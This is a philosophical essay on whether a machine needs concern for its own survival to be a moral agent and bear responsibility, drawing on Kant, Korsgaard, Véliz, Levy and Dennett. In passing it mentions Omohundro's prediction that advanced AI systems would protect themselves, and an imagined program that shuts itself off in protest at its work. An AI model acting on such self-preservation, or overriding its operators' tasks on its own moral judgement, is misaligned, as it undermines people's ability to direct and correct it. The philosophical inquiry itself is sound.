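# Is concern for one's own survival necessary for moral agency and responsibility in machines?

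## Moral agency, responsibility and concern for one's own survival

Moral philosophers mostly write about beings who care whether they live and whether their bodies stay whole. A machine could make morally significant decisions without caring about either. Suppose a trolley with failed brakes is rolling towards five workers, and a maintenance robot at a switch turns it onto a side track, where it kills one worker. The robot is indifferent to its own destruction. If the trolley had been heading for the robot, the robot's control program would have given that fact no weight. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could be to blame for the worker's death. A narrower question is whether the robot's indifference alone would rule out blame, even if it were otherwise as capable of moral thought as an adult human.

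The robot's situation comes from a family of thought experiments about a runaway trolley. Philippa Foot imagined a driver who can steer the trolley away from five track workers and onto one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by at a switch, which is the two-option case. Unlike the driver, who kills the five by doing nothing, the passer-by would only let them die, but Thomson held that the passer-by may still turn the trolley. In the footbridge case, the passer-by can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which most people find far harder to accept. Neither case puts the decision-maker in danger, though Thomson later added an option of turning the trolley onto oneself.

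### Agents, patients and blame

A moral agent is a being whose own acts can be judged morally right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. A being is morally responsible for what it did if it is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Responsibility takes more than causing an outcome, since a loose roof tile can cause a death without being a fitting target of blame.

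Moral agents and moral patients (beings that can be wronged) need not be the same. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) attributes to Kant what he calls the standard view, that agents and patients are the same beings. Environmental ethicists also count animals and perhaps landscapes as patients. Floridi sets aside the idea of an agent that nobody could wrong, because the only example he can offer is a supernatural being such as Aristotle's God. A machine might be a more ordinary example. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that if only conscious beings can be patients, a nonconscious moral agent would not be a patient. So if a machine has nothing to lose, that bears most directly on whether anyone can wrong it, and it takes a further argument to show that the machine cannot do wrong.

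People who discuss the worker's death may be making any of three judgements: that turning the trolley was wrong, that the robot is to blame, or that someone else must answer for what happened. In human cases too, some of these judgements can be true while others are false. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma describes one person injecting another with a drug that causes irresistible rage. He argues that the drugged person does not freely choose what follows. If the drugged person assaults somebody, the assault is still a terrible act, but the person who gave the injection must answer for it. The drug gives the attacker an excuse, which is a fact that reduces blame for an act without making the act right.

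When people look for someone other than a machine to hold responsible, they usually turn to its designers and owners. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) proposes tracing who or what supplied the machine's rules. If another machine supplied them, the same question is asked about that machine, and so on. Under this test, if every chain ends after a finite number of steps at humans outside the system, the machine is not a moral agent and those humans hold all of the responsibility. A mousetrap's chain reaches humans at the first step. A machine-learning system's chain is slightly longer but also ends at humans, because a programmer wrote the fixed program that revises the system's behaviour. An adult of sound mind is not ruled out as a moral agent, because she helps supply her own rules.

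Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that people's goals are also supplied, by culture, education and brain chemistry. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question, still unsettled, of whether a machine that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible. The argument that a robot's goals come from its designer, whatever its merits, has nothing to do with survival. If a designer gave the robot a fear of destruction, that would only add one more rule, and the robot would be no more to blame than before.

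### What "self-preservation" can mean

A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low. This is self-preserving behaviour, which means acting in ways that keep oneself running or intact, whatever the reason. The cleaner can do this without valuing anything.

A delivery robot that plans its own route might avoid a flooded street because it could not deliver parcels if the water wrecked it. Its survival is a means to making deliveries. If driving into the water were the surest way to deliver a parcel, the same planner would choose that route.

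Self-concern is valuing one's own survival or bodily integrity for its own sake, and not only as a means. A machine with self-concern would want to go on existing even if its owners offered a replacement that would do all of its work equally well, whereas the same offer would remove the delivery robot's only reason for staying in one piece. On an ordinary day an observer might see no difference between the machines, since all three would back away from the top of a staircase.

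The robot at the switch has no concern for itself, but it may still step out of a trolley's way because the railway will need it tomorrow. We therefore can't tell whether a machine cares about itself just from seeing that it protects itself.

Self-concern can be concern for one's survival or for one's bodily integrity, which is the wholeness of one's body and its freedom from damage or interference. In humans the two mostly go together, though a surgeon may have to amputate a leg to save a patient. In machines they can separate completely. If technicians keep a full copy of a robot's program and memory, the robot can continue in another body after a trolley crushes its first one. Such a robot might value its survival a great deal and have very little reason to mind losing its body. Technicians could also erase a robot's memory and leave its body undamaged. Whether a restored robot is the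 same individual is disputed, but a machine could care about losing its body without caring about losing its memory, or the reverse. Anyone who holds that responsibility requires self-concern therefore has to say which kind it requires.

### The claim of necessity

The claim that a being can be morally responsible only if it has self-concern could mean at least three things.

- **The concept of responsibility.** Self-concern is part of what "responsible" means, much as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Anyone who calls the indifferent robot blameworthy is then misusing the word.
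- **The ability to understand moral reasons.** A being that has never valued its own life or body cannot grasp what is bad about harm, and so cannot act on the reasons that harm gives.
- **The practice of holding agents to account.** Blame, punishment and the enforcement of promises have a point only where the other party has something to lose.

These versions need different kinds of support. The conceptual version depends on what competent users of the word would say about unusual cases. The version about understanding needs an account of how people come to understand harm. The version about practice needs an account of what blame and punishment are for, and it may establish less than its defenders want, because a practice can lose its usual purpose while the judgement behind it remains correct. Semler observes that if people praise agents to make them happy, praising an agent that cannot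 feel happiness would be out of place. Such an agent could still deserve the praise.

A single possible being that is morally responsible but has no concern for its own survival would refute the claim that moral responsibility requires such concern. The being need not be a machine or even exist, but an imagined case will persuade only people who agree that the description makes sense and that the being would be responsible.

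A soldier who dies to save his comrades may value his life as much as anyone does but judge that theirs matter more, so his sacrifice is not a counterexample to the claim that moral agency requires self-concern. A woman who once valued her life but no longer does, and who then betrays a friend, might show that an agent can be responsible without self-concern at the time of the act, but not that an agent can be responsible without ever having had any. Semler draws a similar distinction for consciousness, between what a being needs to be a moral agent at all and what it needs each time it acts. A robot that had never had self-concern would test both the claim that responsibility requires self-concern at the time of the act and the claim that it requires having had self-concern at some point.

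Self-concern could be necessary for responsibility even though plenty of creatures have it without being responsible. A cat will fight for its life, but nobody considers it a murderer for killing birds. If the cat values its life for its own sake, this shows only that self-concern is not sufficient for responsibility. Similarly, fire needs oxygen, but oxygen alone doesn't cause fire.

### What accounts of moral agency require

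Brey (2014) describes a moral agent, in the standard sense, as a being that can act morally and that others expect to act morally. Behdadi and Munthe see the debate about machines as stuck in a conflict between this standard conception and functionalist ones, which are based on what a system does. If self-concern were an accepted condition of moral agency, one would expect at least the standard conception to include it.

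Himma sets out the standard view, on which an agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Free choice requires at least that the agent directly cause its own behaviour. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people, recognising which facts make a rule relevant, and applying the rule correctly in plain cases. Someone who cannot see that setting fire to a person falls under the rule against murder lacks this capacity. Himma argues that both requirements presuppose consciousness, although neither mentions it, and that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame.

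The standard view comes closest to requiring self-concern when it appeals to pride and shame, which are feelings about oneself. But a person can be deeply ashamed of a betrayal and not care whether she lives another day. Sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, also does not obviously bring a wish to go on existing. A machine that chose freely, knew right from wrong and could feel shame would meet Himma's conditions for moral agency even if it did not value its own future.

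Sullins asks for less than Himma. In his view a robot is a moral agent if it meets three requirements:

1. It is autonomous in the engineer's sense, so that no other agent directly controls it. This excludes remotely operated machines such as the Mars rovers.
2. Its behaviour is so complex, and so seemingly deliberate, that observers have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm.
3. Observers can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

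Sullins's example is a robotic nurse that behaves as if it believed it had a duty to care for its patients. The belief may be only apparent, and the robot does not have to be conscious or a person. Sullins did not think anyone had built such a nurse yet. He compares lesser machines to guard dogs, and assigns most of the praise or blame to their owners and operators. He mentions a machine's own interests once, when he imagines a caregiver robot that must balance them against a patient's. His requirements for moral agency do not include such interests, and the responsibility in the third requirement is owed to someone else.

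Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, leave mental states out of their account of moral agency, an approach they call "mind-less morality". An agent in their sense is interactive (it responds to its surroundings by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Floridi illustrates this with Menace, a device made of 304 matchboxes filled with coloured beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. After each game the operator removes beads for losing moves and adds beads for winning ones. An observer who sees only a series of games would count Menace as an agent because its play improves, but one who also sees the beads would not, because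 it follows a fixed rule.

For an agent to be a moral agent, Floridi requires only that it be capable of acts that cause moral good or evil. He imagines two agents, H and W, in a hospital. Both respond to a patient's condition, make their own decisions and revise their methods based on the results. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other artificial, and Floridi argues that an observer who cannot tell which is which should count both as moral agents.

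Neither agent in the hospital story needs to value its own life to qualify as a moral agent. But this is weaker evidence against the necessity claim than it looks, because Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility. Floridi calls artificial agents accountable sources of moral action but says they are not morally responsible. (Himma uses "accountable" and "morally responsible" interchangeably.) Someone who thinks responsibility requires self-concern could accept the whole hospital story, including that H did something evil, and still deny that a machine in H's place would be to blame.

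A related worry about Sullins is that, as Semler says, both accounts are highly revisionary. Someone who thinks self-concern is necessary could reply that they omit it only because they omit so much else. That reply does not work against more demanding accounts. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, requires that a moral agent respond adequately to moral reasons and be generally responsible for its acts, which takes awareness of their relevant consequences and control over performing them. Semler requires intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and an understanding of why those reasons count. Both deny that consciousness is needed, and neither lists self-concern as a requirement. Semler even suggests that a nonconscious agent might have more desires for the good of others than for its own good, since it would not feel the benefits of satisfying desires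 for its own good.

Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, because nothing that exists today understands morality without being conscious. Critics such as Carissa Véliz hold that a competent moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. If they are right, moral agency requires feelings, but a being could have feelings without valuing its own survival.

Self-concern appears on none of these lists, but responsibility may still require it. Himma does not include consciousness in his two capacities either, but he argues that a being could not have them without it. Those who think self-concern is necessary need a similar argument. They must identify something that responsibility uncontroversially involves, such as an understanding of harm or fitness for blame, and show that a being indifferent to its own survival could not have it.

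## Whether an agent must value its own life to understand harm to others

One possible link between responsibility and self-concern is the understanding of harm. Parents often teach children about harm by asking them to imagine suffering it themselves. When a boy bites another child, his father asks how he would like being bitten, and the question works because the boy would hate it. A robot that did not mind damage to its body could truthfully answer that it would not care. This might suggest that such a robot cannot see what is wrong with hurting people.

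The argument behind this thought has four steps:

1. An agent is morally responsible for harming someone only if it can grasp why the harm matters.
2. An agent can grasp why harm matters only from its own case, by knowing what it is like when something bad happens to it.
3. If nothing that happens to an agent matters to it, it has no such case to draw on.
4. If an agent does not value its own life or bodily integrity for its own sake, nothing that happens to it matters to it.

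If all four steps are true, an agent without self-concern is never morally responsible for harm. Few people would deny that an agent has no case of its own to draw on if nothing matters to it, but the other three steps are open to dispute. The argument also covers only harm, and a robot could act wrongly without harming anyone, for example by breaking a confidence.

### Responsibility without understanding

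Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that an agent can be responsible without grasping why harm matters. Gogoshin starts from P. F. Strawson's view that responsible people are the fitting targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and argues that these attitudes respond mostly to behaviour, because nobody can observe another person's reasons. If a man helps a neighbour carry a sofa, people approve without checking whether he did it to impress onlookers. Blame and praise also shape people much as training does, by making certain acts feel unpleasant or pleasant until the habit persists without those feelings.

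On Gogoshin's account, an agent becomes responsible once it can reliably behave as moral norms require. Humans acquire this ability through their sensitivity to approval and disapproval, whereas a robot could acquire it through programming. Gogoshin leaves the question of whether moral norms can be programmed to engineers, but argues that a robot that could reliably follow them would be a responsible member of the moral community, even if it didn't understand them.

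This reasoning has a gap, because responsibility need not consist in behaviour even if observers can judge only behaviour. Similarly, a doctor may have only a rash to go by when diagnosing a disease that is not itself a rash. People also revise their blame when they learn more about someone's reasons. They would not treat a nurse as a poisoner once they learned that she gave a fatal dose because a colleague had swapped the labels. Gogoshin also thinks that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. That would make a fraudster who has cheated his clients for thirty years less responsible than one who cheated once, but most people would say the opposite.

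Gogoshin also makes a concession that defenders of self-concern can use. There is a higher grade of agency, moral autonomy, which involves acting for moral reasons themselves, and only agents who have it are responsible in the deepest sense. Gogoshin does not expect robots to reach it. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires self-concern could reply that this deepest sense was the one at issue all along. (Gogoshin also concedes that robots cannot feel guilt or suffer under blame, which bears on whether there is any point in blaming them, as does Daniel Dennett's worry about agents that are invulnerable.)

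Some philosophers have argued that psychopaths can be responsible without fully understanding harm, and Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, describes two such views. On the first, knowing that an act is against the rules may be enough. On the second, people deserve blame for the attitudes their acts express, so someone who hurts others with complete disregard for their interests is to blame because of his indifference, which does not excuse him. A robot that could recite the railway's safety rules might meet the first standard. Whether it was to blame on the second view would depend on how much weight it gave the worker, and its attitude to its own destruction would be irrelevant.

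So responsibility may not require understanding harm. Still, Gudmunsen, Semler and Himma all require an agent to respond to moral reasons or know right from wrong, and an agent that had no idea why injuries matter would struggle to do either. The more interesting dispute is over where that understanding can come from.

### Learning about harm from one's own case

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that an agent can understand the pain it inflicts only if it has felt pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but feels nothing. It gives to charity and betrays its friends without joy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in the tasks they take over from people, and that neither could be a moral agent.

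Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave. Similarly, a robot that carries a stranger's shopping is only following an instruction, because it doesn't know how aching arms feel. Feelings also provide the motive to avoid harming others. People who imagine injuring someone remember their own pain and flinch, and Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone would not motivate them. The "values" of an algorithm that feels nothing would be only a list of items with numerical weights.

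Semler replies that people have two concepts of pain. One comes from being in pain themselves and includes what it feels like, and the other is the one they use when somebody else is in pain. An agent that had only the second would still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler argues that this knowledge is enough for the agent to know its obligations and carry them out.

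Semler uses a test from the philosopher Alison Hills to say what understanding a moral reason requires beyond knowing it. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and put it in her own words. She can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, including in similar cases she has not met before. The robot at the switch might pass every part of this test. It could explain that the worker it killed had expected to see his children grow up, and it could work out without help that the same consideration counts against leaving a gate open near a school.

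People's moral understanding extends beyond their own experience. Semler points out that people can see why it is wrong to make octopuses suffer, though nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus. A man who has never been betrayed can still know enough about disloyalty to avoid it. Véliz can accept these examples because she does not require matching experiences. She thinks someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, as long as he has some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Everyone in Semler's examples has that sense. Even the few people born unable to feel physical pain know other kinds of distress. Human examples therefore cannot settle whether a being without any experience could have moral understanding.

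One's own experience is an unreliable guide to how others feel. Levy quotes a rapist who could not understand why his victims were frightened: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He judged their fear by his own and got it wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a milder case, a man who is cold towards other people's suffering, perhaps because he bears his own patiently and expects the same of everyone. Both men could have corrected their mistakes by listening to what other people said about their own suffering. A robot could do this too, even without artificial empathy.

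A defender of the appeal to one's own case might answer that reports of suffering mean something only to a listener who has minded something. That may be right, but minding something is a much weaker requirement than valuing one's own life.

### Pain without a wish to go on living

Suppose engineers build a robot that feels real pain when something crushes its foot, and that wants the pain to stop, but has no preference about whether anyone turns it on again after tonight. It would know from experience how it hurts a worker when a trolley wheel crushes their foot, so it has the knowledge that Véliz requires even though it does not value its survival. If it would also accept the painless removal of its foot, it does not value its bodily integrity either. Véliz's argument therefore supports requiring sentience, but not self-concern.

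Véliz observes that nobody needs an algorithm's permission to terminate it, because algorithms have no values of their own, and she treats their indifference to their own existence as a sign of this. She also considers the objection that a chess program fails to be a moral agent only because chess is all it can do. She answers that a program that morally opposed its own work could at least shut itself off in protest. Such a program would show moral agency by ending its own operation, and nothing in her example requires it to mind doing so. She also rejects the suggestion that a machine's tendency to protect itself, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in advanced systems, would amount to moral motivation.

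Véliz comes closer to the necessity claim in a footnote, where she assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, so a being that nobody could wrong could not do wrong. She does not argue for this, and Semler's account allows for agents that are not patients. But even if she is right, the robot with the painful foot would be a moral patient, because people could wrong it by hurting it.

Cases in which the victim feels no pain are harder for such a robot. The worker on the side track, for example, may have died instantly. A being that knew about suffering but had never wanted to live might see why torture is wrong without seeing why a painless killing is. On Levy's account of death, a person thinks of herself as someone who lasts through time and has plans and projects, and killing her does a special harm by cutting those off. Most animals, on this account, have an interest in avoiding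 suffering but not in continuing to live. An animal-like machine could therefore fully understand pain without understanding how death harms a person.

This is a better argument for self-concern than any argument from pain. But if death is bad because it interrupts projects, an agent could learn why it is bad by having projects, and projects do not require self-concern. Suppose a robot has spent ten years restoring a viaduct because it values the viaduct for its own sake. It would be content for another robot to finish the work. If the owners decided to demolish the viaduct, the robot would know what it is to have a project fail.

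Human plans are different, because people are usually part of what they want. The worker wanted to watch his daughter grow up himself. To understand this, the viaduct robot would have to extend its understanding from wants that leave it out to wants that include the person who has them. Véliz accepts that people can make a comparable extension from pains they have felt to the pains of childbirth. It is hard to see why an agent could do this with pains but not with wants.

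The last step of the argument is false, because an agent can mind pain, the failure of its work or the death of a friend without valuing its own life or body.

### Kant and Korsgaard on valuing oneself

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that if people had no duties to themselves, they would have no duties at all. He reasons that a person can recognise an obligation to someone else only by binding himself, because the law that binds him comes from his own practical reason, not from his feelings.

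Kant sees that the idea of a duty to oneself looks contradictory. A lender can release a borrower from a debt, so someone who owed himself a duty could apparently release himself whenever he liked. Kant resolves this by considering a human being in two ways, as a natural creature with reason and as a free being capable of obligation. The free being binds the natural one, which cannot cancel the duty.

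Kant holds that a human being's first duty to himself as an animal being, though not the most important, is to preserve himself. This rules out suicide, because a person who kills himself destroys a subject of morality and so removes morality from the world as far as he can. It also rules out maiming oneself. Kant's examples are giving away or selling a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth, and being castrated to make an easier living as a singer. He permits amputating a diseased organ that threatens one's life. He thinks that cutting one's hair is no crime against oneself, but that cutting it to sell it is not entirely free from blame.

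Kant holds that duties to oneself are a condition of having any duties, and that self-preservation is a duty to oneself. It does not follow that a being that does not care about preserving itself has no duties. Kant makes the ability to bind oneself by reason the condition of all duty, and the duty to preserve one's life follows from that ability for beings with animal bodies. A person who neglects this duty does wrong, and he could not do so unless he was already a moral agent.

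A person can have a duty to preserve his life without wanting to live. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that most people take anxious care of their lives because they want to live, and that this care has no moral worth. He contrasts them with a man whose misfortunes have taken away his taste for life. The man longs for death but keeps himself alive from duty, and Kant says that his conduct has moral content. The man has no self-concern in the sense at issue here, but if he harmed somebody, his lack of a wish to live would give Kant no reason to excuse him.

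By the same reasoning, a robot that could bind itself by its own reason might have a duty not to let a trolley crush it for nothing, whether or not it minded being crushed. The serious Kantian objection to robot responsibility is that the law a robot follows may come from its designer's reason rather than its own. Like other arguments about designers, this objection does not depend on whether the robot cares about its own survival.

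Christine Korsgaard gives valuing oneself a larger role. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she begins from the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act. People answer by appealing to what she calls practical identities, descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "mother" or "teacher". A person could give up any one of these identities, but she needs at least one to have any reason to act. She has this need because she is human, a reflective animal that cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts on reasons is committed to valuing her own humanity.

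Korsgaard then argues from one's own humanity to that of others. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You would dislike it, but you would also think that your tormentor had a reason to stop because you are a person. The stranger is a person too, so you have a reason to stop. The father asked his son the same question, and Korsgaard adds an argument to it. Her argument assumes that reasons are public, so that one person's humanity gives reasons to everybody. An egoist could reply that each person's humanity gives reasons only to that person, and many critics have thought that Korsgaard does not fully answer this objection.

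Even if every step succeeds, an agent need not value its survival. Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose one's ends and act on reasons. She thinks that betraying the identities that matter most to a person can be as bad as death or worse, so an agent who values her humanity may prefer to die. Valuing this capacity can also be separate from valuing survival when no such betrayal is at stake. A man can respect his sister's right to run her own life and accept her decision to refuse treatment that would prolong it. Similarly, a robot could take its own choices seriously and be indifferent to how many more it would get to make.

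### People who do not value their lives

Some people do not value their own lives, and others still hold them responsible. Suppose a pilot who wants to die locks the cockpit door and flies a full passenger plane into a hillside. The victims' families are no less outraged because he wanted to die. He locked the door because he knew that everyone else on board wanted to live and would try to stop him. That knowledge alone does not prove that he understood why their lives mattered, since a callous man could have predicted the same thing. But people who blame the pilot assume that he could have understood, and learning that he no longer cared about his own life would not make them doubt it.

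The pilot is often a better test case than a suicide bomber because he regards his own life as worthless. A bomber who believes he is giving up something precious for a cause still values his life, as does a soldier who dies for his comrades.

He may be ill, and illness can reduce blame, but it matters which effects of the illness reduce it. Imagine two drivers with equally severe depression, which has slowed their reactions and impaired their judgement to the same degree. One is afraid of dying, while the other does not care whether she wakes up tomorrow. Each drives home drunk and injures a cyclist. The effects of depression on their judgement might partly excuse both drivers, but the second driver's indifference to her own death is no reason to blame her less.

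The second driver also straps her son into his seat before every journey, and she easily sees what a crash would do to him. Many depressed people feel excessive guilt about their effect on others, which would be strange if people who were indifferent to their own lives could not understand harm to others.

A person can lack concern for their own bodily integrity and still want to live. Some people feel that one of their healthy limbs does not belong to them and want a surgeon to remove it. Someone who wanted to lose his own leg would still be to blame for breaking another person's.

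Despair sometimes distorts a person's view of harm to others. A father who finds life unbearable may assume that his children's lives are like his and convince himself that they would be better off dead. If he kills them, people may feel some pity as well as horror, because he misjudged what death would mean for them. But another man might loathe his own life without supposing that his children loathe theirs, so losing concern for oneself does not make this mistake inevitable.

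### Psychopathy and concern for one's own future

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. It is the best human evidence that self-concern is linked to understanding harm, because many psychopaths seem to neglect their own futures as well as other people.

Researchers have tried to measure what psychopaths understand with a task first used on children. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would be wrong whatever the teacher said. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that a small group of imprisoned psychopaths tended to say both kinds of act would be wrong even if an authority allowed them. Blair suggested that they could not tell the two kinds of rule apart and answered this way to seem reformed, hoping for early release.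 Levy notes that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

Later results were more favourable to psychopaths. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl told their participants that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, which removed the incentive to condemn everything. Psychopaths then sorted the acts as well as the other participants. Levy objects that the researchers asked what most people think, which tests whether psychopaths know how others use moral language. An anthropologist can list a community's taboos without believing in any of them. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores, which fits Levy's reading but does not prove that psychopaths lack moral beliefs of their own.

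Levy therefore adds an argument that does not depend on whether psychopaths know the rules. It concerns mental time travel, the ability to relive past episodes of one's life and imagine future ones. People need this ability to carry out long projects, because they have to see what they do today as part of something that may take years. Levy argues that someone who is poor at mental time travel will have a weak grasp of what it is to be a person with plans, and so of what a person loses by being harmed or killed. When a psychopath with this weakness kills someone, his intention is closer to an ordinary person's intention in harming an animal. Levy concludes that he deserves considerably less blame, and in some cases perhaps none.

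The evidence that poor mental time travel causes callousness is thin. In interviews, one prisoner said that he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Another said that he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. In two studies, psychopaths remembered emotional material less well than other people, but Levy allows that blunted emotions could explain this instead of poor memory. Another study linked the feeling of being stuck in the present to weaker autobiographical memory and to callous, manipulative traits, but it did not examine psychopaths directly. Levy limits the argument to lower-functioning psychopaths, since some others plan successful careers, and does not defend the account of personhood behind it.

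Mental time travel also differs from self-concern. A widow might picture the next ten years of her life in painful detail and not want any of them. If Levy is right, a responsible agent must be able to imagine having a future but does not have to want one.

Jane Kisbey's account of psychopathy is more favourable to the necessity claim. Kisbey (2021) argues against Levy that psychopaths can imagine what they will feel later but do not care about it. She calls them extreme future discounters, who weigh only their present interests, and quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's remark about a patient that the consequences "occurred to him, but rather casually". In her thesis, *On the nature of psychopathy*, she describes psychopaths as capable of mental time travel but not of "self-sympathy". In a summary of the project, she concludes that psychopaths have diminished responsibility because they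 are incapable of future self-interest. In *Empathy and Psychopaths' Inability to Grieve*, Cholbi also connects concern for oneself with concern for others, and traces psychopaths' difficulty with grief to a weak empathy that extends to their own past and present selves.

This still does not show that responsibility requires self-concern. Kisbey's psychopath cares a great deal about his present self. He would jump out of the way of a trolley, and he might rob a shop because he wants the money tonight. In Kisbey's view, his responsibility is also diminished, not necessarily absent. And she attributes to him an inability to care about both his future self and other people. If a single deficit produces both kinds of indifference, his neglect of his own future does not cause his callousness.

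Indifference to oneself and indifference to others can occur separately. The depressed driver does not care about her own future but protects her son, while a high-functioning psychopath may look after his career for decades and ruin his colleagues. A robot that was indifferent to itself but took the workers' interests seriously would resemble the driver much more than the psychopath.

Psychopaths may also be less indifferent to outcomes than these accounts suggest. PsyPost, a science news site, reported a study of 62 men by Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues in which psychopathic traits were associated with difficulty learning from regret, but not with feeling it less. Véliz cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that lower sensitivity to pain may contribute to their indifference to other people's suffering. That would be some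 evidence that people learn about harm from their own case, but it would show that they need sensitivity to pain, not a desire to survive.

Even perfect evidence about what psychopaths feel might not decide whether they are to blame. Semler suggests that they could be bad moral agents who understand the reasons but do not act on them, or that they could lack agency because of broader problems with governing themselves. In *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, a reply to an earlier paper of Levy's, Matravers doubts that anyone can complete the argument without entering metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. It is unclear whether a psychopath has a reason to spare his victims regardless of what he cares about, or only if sparing them would serve something he cares about. It is therefore also unclear whether a robot that cares about nothing could have a reason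 to spare anyone.

### Never having valued anything

Someone who thinks self-concern is necessary can accept most of these judgements without accepting the conclusion. The depressed driver remembers wanting to live, Kant's unhappy man once had a taste for life, and the pilot was presumably afraid of death as a child. All of them also still value something, even if it is only a grudge. A machine may never have valued anything, and the human cases don't show that such an agent could be responsible.

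The defender could compare these people to a man who went blind as an adult and remembers red, and the machine to a woman blind from birth. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that a blind person with a device for detecting colours would still miss part of what "red" means, and that an agent without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler answers that this sets the standard too high. The woman can learn that blue calms people and why it does, and can use this information correctly. She therefore has a concept of blue, though it may be less rich than the man's.

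It is also unclear why having valued one's life in the past should matter, except for the knowledge it leaves behind. Suppose a robot values its life for twenty years and then stops. Technicians then copy its program and memory into a new machine. If the copy is a new individual, it has never valued its life, but it has every memory the original can draw on when thinking about a worker's death. If the original understands why the death is bad, the copy seems to understand it equally well. An agent's history would then matter only through what the agent now knows, and an agent might be able to acquire the same knowledge in another way. Anyone who treats the two machines differently has to explain what the original understands about the death that the copy does not.

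The appeal to other values is more convincing, but it changes the claim. If the driver remains responsible because she still loves her son, responsibility requires an agent to value something, but not necessarily its own life. This revised claim has some appeal, because an agent to which nothing had ever mattered would have trouble understanding what it is for something to matter to someone else. On Korsgaard's account, it would also have no reason to act at all.

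Defenders of the revised claim need an account of valuing that some otherwise capable machine would fail to meet, or the claim would exclude no additional machines. Véliz holds that beings that do not feel cannot value, but this account turns the revised claim into a requirement of sentience. Semler prefers a view on which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it involves feeling. On that view, a machine that reliably acted for moral reasons would already want something, such as the safety of other people, and would meet the revised condition without having to feel anything.

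Those who think an agent must have valued something to understand harm to others must also explain why a little experience of valuing makes such a difference. Semler makes a similar demand of those who think moral understanding requires at least a little conscious experience. They have to show why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why slight experience of something unpleasant should enable an agent to understand the rest of morality. Similarly, those who require valuing must explain why a man who had only ever cared about his stamp collection could understand the harm in a murder, while a machine that had learned in detail what people hope for and fear could not. If his attachment to the stamps is enough, then so is a robot's attachment to a viaduct or to the lives of five workers, even if the robot has never cared what happens to itself.

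## Whether promises and punishment need an agent with something to lose

A robot might understand harm as well as anyone and still give people no way to hold it to its word. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) describes how he once challenged his students at Tufts University to write the specifications for a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than for a human owner. The robot had to have, and deserve, the legal standing of a morally responsible agent, which small children do not have. Meeting this requirement was harder than making a robot that could understand the clauses and hold a pen.

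Dennett thought robots would struggle to meet the challenge because, like Superman, they are "too invulnerable to be able to make a credible promise". If a robot broke the contract, a court could lock it up, but confinement would barely inconvenience a machine unless its makers had given it a desire to roam. A clever machine that knew its own design might find a way to switch that desire off. The court could also have the robot dismantled, but this would not kill it if somebody kept its design and software.

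To show how much depends on this, Dennett imagines that people could make weekly backups of themselves. A man could dive headfirst off a high bridge on Saturday without a bungee cord. On Sunday morning technicians would start his Friday backup, and he could watch a video of a death he did not remember.

An agent can care about its own survival and still be impossible to threaten with death. The diver may love his life and jump only because he has backups and does not expect to lose it. A robot with no backup could lose everything in the same fall and not mind, so a threat of destruction would not move it either. A court could make the diver afraid again by ordering technicians to erase his backups, but no such order would trouble the robot.

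### Hobbes and Hart on fear and vulnerability

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that words alone are too weak to hold people to their agreements. He says they can be strengthened by fear of the consequences of breaking one's word, or by pride in not needing to break it. Hobbes thought this kind of pride too rare to rely on, which left fear. In chapter 15 he adds that agreements need a power behind them that can impose a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their word.

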